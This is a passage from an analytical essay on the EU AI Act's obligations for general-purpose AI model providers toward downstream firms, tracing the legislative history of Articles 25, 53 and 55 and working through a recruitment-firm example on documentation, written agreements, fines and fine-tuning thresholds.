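The same draft kept a version of the Council's Article 4b for general-purpose systems. Providers of these systems would have to give downstream providers all the information needed for compliance. Any system that deployers could use directly for a high-risk purpose would have to meet adapted high-risk requirements, and a provider that excluded such uses would be expected to block them by technical means. The draft omitted the October proposal that downstream providers be able to test models, as well as Parliament's customer checks.

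The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after what Gstrein and colleagues describe as a 36-hour marathon. The deal kept basic duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for models with systemic risk. The November draft had presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities, one of its grounds for finding systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The deal lowered this threshold to 10^25. The November draft had also required every provider to evaluate its models, but the deal required this only for models with systemic risk. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council approved it in May.

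### Where the final wording came from

The law firm Schoenherr (2024) published the agreed text as it stood on 21 January 2024, before the final renumbering. Comparing it with the earlier drafts shows where much of the wording came from. Where a provision resembles an earlier draft only in substance, the link between them is an inference.

| Final Act | Earlier text | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
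| Recital 85, on general-purpose systems as components | Council position, December 2022 | Shown: nearly identical sentences |
| Article 25(4), on written agreements with suppliers | Parliament's compromise, April 2023 | Shown: the same list of supplies and forms of help |
| Article 53, on information for downstream providers | Presidency draft, November 2023 | Shown: nearly identical wording |
| | Article 4b (Council) and Article 28b (Parliament) | Inferred for the individual clauses; the presidency said it had merged both positions |
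| Article 53, on copyright | Presidency draft, November 2023 | Shown: nearly identical wording |
| | Parliament's disclosure duty for generative models | Inferred from similar aims |
| Article 55, on systemic risk | Presidency draft, November 2023 | Shown: closely matching duties |
| | Parliament's risk duties for all foundation models | Inferred; the final duties cover far fewer models |

The final Act kept the Council's component language but dropped the duties attached to it. Recital 85 repeats that general-purpose systems may be components of high-risk systems, and states that their providers should "closely cooperate" with the providers of those systems. In 2022 the Council had used the same reasoning to introduce a binding Article 4b, which made such cooperation compulsory. The final Act does not apply the high-risk requirements to a general-purpose system merely because someone might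 use it for a high-risk purpose, so the recital only recommends cooperation.

Parliament's contract clause became binding law, but without the words "including foundation models". The agreed text still implies that models are among the components it covers. A recital exempts suppliers of free and open-source "AI components other than general-purpose AI models" from these duties. Excluding models from that exemption would make little sense if they were not components.

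### How much the component argument explains

Lawmakers justified the information duties with the same reasons as the component argument. In its April draft, Parliament cited downstream firms' lack of control over a model's development and the resulting "power imbalance". The Spanish presidency wrote in October that these firms needed information to build safe and compliant systems. In the agreed text, lawmakers explained that the firms need a good understanding of a model both to integrate it and to meet their own obligations. An integrator needs the robot arm's assembly instructions for the same reasons.

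There is much less evidence that lawmakers copied the law on components. The recitals introducing these duties do not cite the rules on partly completed machinery or safety components. The agreed text does call models "essential components of AI systems", but it does so to explain that a model needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. Lawmakers could have arrived at the same duty to inform from the facts of the AI market, without knowing how EU law treats components.

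The systemic-risk duties have a different origin. The agreed text lists risks such as help with developing weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves, which can arise even if no other firm builds on the model. Kutterer compares the two levels of duty to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which sets basic duties for all platforms and stricter duties for very large ones. She traces the computing threshold to research on advanced AI. A July 2023 paper suggested 10^26 operations as an example of a simple threshold. The presidency used the same figure in November, but this does not prove that the drafters took it from the paper.

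The component argument explains part of this tier. The November draft also counted a model as systemic if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. A defect in such a model could spread to many products, which was one of the original arguments for giving providers duties.

The copyright duties protect authors and other rightholders, who may have no connection with the firms that build on a model. They rest on the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets rightholders opt their works out of text and data mining. The agreed text relaxes the transparency duties for open-source models without systemic risk but keeps the copyright duties, because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what its developer trained it on.

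The release of ChatGPT cannot explain why lawmakers first considered these duties, because the Council had already been working on the subject for a year when OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2022 that many member states had commented since the Slovenian text. The French text contained a binding duty to inform downstream providers six months before the release, and the ambassadors approved the Council's final wording twelve days before it. Gstrein and colleagues, however, write that ChatGPT's popularity, an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, surprised EU legislators and started a debate on whether general-purpose AI needed specific laws.

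ChatGPT's release probably explains much of what came later. The drafts from before the release covered only systems that might have high-risk uses, and contained no special duties for generative AI, copyright or systemic risk. These all appeared in 2023, when Parliament, unlike the Council, had time to respond to the new products. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier drafts came from governments and the April draft came from Parliament, which might have asked for broader duties anyway. Still, the timing suggests that the component argument best explains the duty to inform, and that ChatGPT best explains the duties that apply however a model is later used.

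## What model providers now owe the firms that build on their models

The recruitment firm can use these duties as soon as it starts choosing a model. Under Article 53(1)(b), a model provider must keep documentation up to date and make it available to firms that intend to build the model into an AI system. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

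The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation. The provider must describe the model's intended tasks, the kinds of AI system it can go into, its licence and its acceptable use policy. It must also give the model's architecture and number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means needed to integrate the model, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. Test results and known weaknesses are not on the list, but the recruitment firm could still ask for them, because the list is only a minimum and a firm can hardly understand a model's limitations without them.

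### The documentation form

The transparency chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these requirements into a form that providers can fill in. The form shows whether each item is meant for downstream providers, national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. Signatories must give downstream providers their items without waiting for a request, while the authorities get theirs only on request.

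The recruitment firm would learn from the form whether the training data came from web crawling, users or other sources, and how the provider cleaned and filtered it. Only the authorities could get the provider's answers on what it did about identifiable biases in the data, which regions and languages the data covered, and why it made its main design choices. The answer on bias would clearly be useful to the firm too, since its tool might mark down applicants with career breaks.

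On request, a signatory must also give the firm any additional information it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act. The signatory must normally do so within 14 days, but may again protect its trade secrets. The chapter has no procedure for settling disputes over whether the firm needs the information or whether that information is a trade secret.

The 14-day limit binds only signatories. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta declined to sign. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

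Providers of free and open-source models owe none of this documentation if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, unless the model has systemic risk. PPC Land adds that a provider loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use of the model.

### The written agreement

If the firm builds a high-risk system, Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between the firm and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes for the system. The agreement must specify, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art, the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply fully with the Act.

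The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added the words "AI model" to the paragraph in July 2026, and none of its 47 recitals explains why. The 2024 wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 25*, listed "tools, services, components, or processes" directly after "an AI system". The open-source exemption already implied that the paragraph covered models, so the amendment mainly prevents a model provider from arguing that the paragraph does not apply to it.

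The Act leaves the contents of the agreement to the parties. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes what suppliers might provide for each high-risk requirement. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. The paper's series received "support and/or input" from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the contents.

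Under Schnurr's list, the recruitment firm could ask which risks the provider had identified and tested for, and how the model's performance varies between contexts. It could also request any bias assessment results, access to relevant logs, and notice of updates and serious incidents. These items would fill several gaps in the documentation form, but they are proposals, and a provider could offer less if the firm could still comply.

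A small firm may have trouble negotiating even that much. Article 25 allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary contract terms, but it doesn't include the ban on unfair terms that Parliament proposed in 2023.

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components from the written agreement requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A developer that publishes an open-source general-purpose model may therefore have to make a written agreement with the recruitment firm, even though it may owe no Annex XII documentation. If the firm downloads the model, the developer may not know that the firm is using it.

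### Turning a general system to a high-risk use

Suppose an employer sets up an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants instead of using the recruitment firm. The employer has changed the chatbot's intended purpose and made it high-risk, so under Article 25(1) the employer becomes its provider. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but must cooperate closely with the employer under Article 25(2).

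The 2024 text described this cooperation only in general terms, as information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, adds that it includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a high-risk provider's obligations;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

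Annex XII leaves out this kind of information, but Article 25(2) binds the original provider of an AI system, and a model alone is not a system. In Schnurr's example, OpenAI provides both the GPT model and the ChatGPT system, while Microsoft's Copilot is a system that uses OpenAI's model. OpenAI would owe the cooperation if the employer adapted ChatGPT, but Microsoft would owe it if the employer adapted Copilot. According to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to the providers of general-purpose models. The adopted text does this through the written agreement in paragraph 4, where the three items above are not compulsory.

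The original provider can also opt out of Article 25(2) by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The 2024 version, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 25* prints beside the new one, described the effect as releasing the provider from handing over documentation. The new version also releases it from the obligation to cooperate. Unlike the Council's 2022 opt-out, this one does not expressly require good faith.

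### Duties owed whatever the product

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies only to models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission counts risks to safety, risks to fundamental rights and loss of control over the model as systemic risks. The provider has these duties whether another firm builds the model into a recruitment tool or a recipe app, and even if no other firm uses it. The firm building the recruitment tool may benefit from a safer model, but Article 55 does not require the provider to give it any documents.

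### Who can be fined

Until July 2026, the Act set no maximum fine for breaching Article 25(2) or (4), though member states could set their own penalties. The Digital Omnibus added both paragraphs to the list in Article 99(4). The maximum is now €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Future of Life Institute, *Chapter XII*). For small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, the next size up, the lower amount applies. A model provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a recruitment firm with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000.

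The recruitment firm also risks a fine, because Article 25(4) requires both parties to make the agreement. If the model provider refused to negotiate, the firm could point to the rule that authorities must consider each party's degree of responsibility and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. Fining the provider would not get the firm its information, but the prospect of a fine may make a large provider more willing to negotiate.

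The new point covers the obligations of "providers and operators", while Article 25(4) places its duty on any "third party" that supplies something for the system. An operator is a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. The Act counts the developer of an AI system or a general-purpose AI model as a provider, so authorities can fine the maker of the recruitment firm's language model.

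A company that sells only training data, testing tools or a narrow model that extracts dates from CVs fits none of these definitions. It must make the written agreement, but on the ordinary reading it cannot be fined under Article 99(4) for failing to do so. Member states' general power to set penalties does not clearly cover such a company either, since it also refers to infringements by operators.

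The Act defines "operator", and courts are usually reluctant to extend a penalty beyond its wording, so a supplier outside the definitions would have a good case that the penalty does not apply to it. The argument for a wider reading is that every provider is already an operator, which makes "providers and operators" redundant unless lawmakers meant "operators" in a looser sense.

A separate provision, Article 101, lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to the same maximum for breaching Article 53.

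### Different dates

Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office can enforce it from August 2026 against new models, and from August 2027 against models that were already on the market when it took effect (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The recruitment firm can therefore already demand the Annex XII documentation for a new model.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 25 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The Act already contains the new fines, but nobody can breach Article 25 before those dates.

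If the recruitment firm puts its tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once the firm significantly changes the tool's design. The Regulation's recital on this exception does not address updates to the underlying model, which could change the tool's rankings without any work by the firm.

AI in machinery will mostly stay outside Article 25. The Digital Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's product list where only a few of the Act's articles apply, not including Article 25. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. These requirements must reflect articles of the Act that include those on risk management, data and incident reporting, but they need not reflect the one on written agreements with suppliers. A firm that builds a language model into a robot's safety system may therefore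 have a weaker claim to the model provider's help than the recruitment firm, although Article 53 still binds the model provider.

### The recruitment firm's fine-tuned model

Suppose the provider used 3 × 10^24 operations to train its model, and the recruitment firm uses another 10^21 to fine-tune it on earlier job applications. The compute used for the original model is well above 10^23 operations, the Commission's guideline for a general-purpose model that generates language, but below 10^25, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

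Fine-tuning can make the firm a model provider as well. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission set the threshold at one-third of the computation used to train the original model, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* expects firms to pass only in exceptional circumstances. The calculation is:

- **Threshold:** (3 × 10^24) ÷ 3 = 10^24 operations.
- **The firm's share:** 10^21 ÷ (3 × 10^24) = 1/3,000, or about 0.03%.

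The firm would have to use more than 1,000 times as much computation to pass the threshold. In practice it may not know how much computation was used to train the original model, because under the documentation form providers give that figure only to the authorities. If the firm cannot estimate the figure, the threshold for a model without systemic risk becomes one-third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields. The fine-tuning uses 3% of that amount.

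Even if its modification exceeded the threshold, the firm would owe a model provider's duties only for that modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The threshold does not apply to the original provider, whose later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The firm is still responsible for the recruitment tool as the provider of a high-risk AI system, as it would be if it had done no fine-tuning. From December 2027 the tool must meet all the high-risk requirements, and the job applications the firm used for fine-tuning must meet the Act's standards for training data. The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is also a poor guide to its effect on applicants. A small amount of fine-tuning on a company's past hiring decisions could teach the model to repeat a preference for people without career breaks.

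### Where the scheme fails

The written agreement works best when the firm buys directly from the model provider. Schnurr describes several common arrangements in which the firm instead rents the model through a cloud company or builds on another company's general-purpose system, and so may have no contract with the model provider. Article 25(4) appears to require an agreement with each supplier, but the firm cannot make one with a company that it cannot identify or that does not know its model is in use.

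Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, make this harder. One agent may combine several models and use outside services, such as a search engine, while it runs. An agent that analyses job applications could involve so many suppliers that separate agreements with each would be practically impossible. The models may also behave differently together than they do alone, so even with complete information about each model, the recruitment firm would still have to test the whole system to see how it treats applicants.

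Trade secrets cause difficulty even between firms with a contract. Suppliers may regard performance data as commercially sensitive, but the provider of a high-risk system may need it to show that the system is accurate. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4. This may be a drafting error, since paragraph 3 requires no disclosure. Schnurr relies on a recital that extends the protection to written agreements. He also suggests that suppliers could give the most sensitive information to a regulator or a trusted third party, but acknowledges that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for either option.

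Suppliers may also try to exclude high-risk uses in their terms. Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one in Article 25(2), but Schnurr would allow such exclusions unless the supplier knew of and accepted the use, or marketed its product for it. A provider that sold its model to recruitment firms could not then rely on standard terms that forbade recruitment. These exceptions would not help a firm whose supplier did not know what the firm was building.

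Schnurr's main remedy is to pass information along the chain of existing contracts. The recruitment firm would make an agreement with its direct supplier, which would get what it needed from its own suppliers, and so on up to the model provider. Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under Article 25(4). This is much more practical than asking the firm to find every supplier, because each company probably knows its own suppliers.

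Article 25(4) does not clearly require anyone further up the chain to answer. Schnurr leaves those exchanges to contracts and asks for guidance on them. Article 53 partly helps, because it already requires a model provider to give documentation to the company that builds a general-purpose system on its model. But that documentation may lack the details needed for recruitment, and a company in the middle has little reason to press for them unless its own contract requires it.

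The remedy would also narrow the duties of large suppliers, which could benefit some of the companies that supported the series. Schnurr's practical objections to separate agreements are still sound, but the case for freeing distant suppliers from the duty is weaker than the case for letting information travel through intermediaries. The European Commission could accept the use of intermediaries while keeping the duty on distant suppliers in the guidelines on value-chain responsibilities that it announced in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

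### Model providers and makers of partly completed machinery

| | Maker of partly completed machinery, such as a robot arm | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Technical file for the authorities; the buyer has no right to see it | Technical documentation for the authorities; separate Annex XII documentation for downstream providers |
| Instructions | Assembly instructions with the conditions for safe installation | Technical means of integration; further help by written agreement if the system is high-risk |
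| Declaration | Declaration of incorporation stating which safety requirements the product meets | None |
| Testing | Risk assessment against the relevant requirements, with test results in the file | Evaluation results in the documentation for the authorities; extra evaluation for systemic risk; test access for customers only if agreed |
| Exclusion of uses | Does not end the maker's duties | Does not end Article 53 duties; Article 25(4) has no express opt-out |
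| Penalties | Set by each member state | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for smaller firms under Article 99) |
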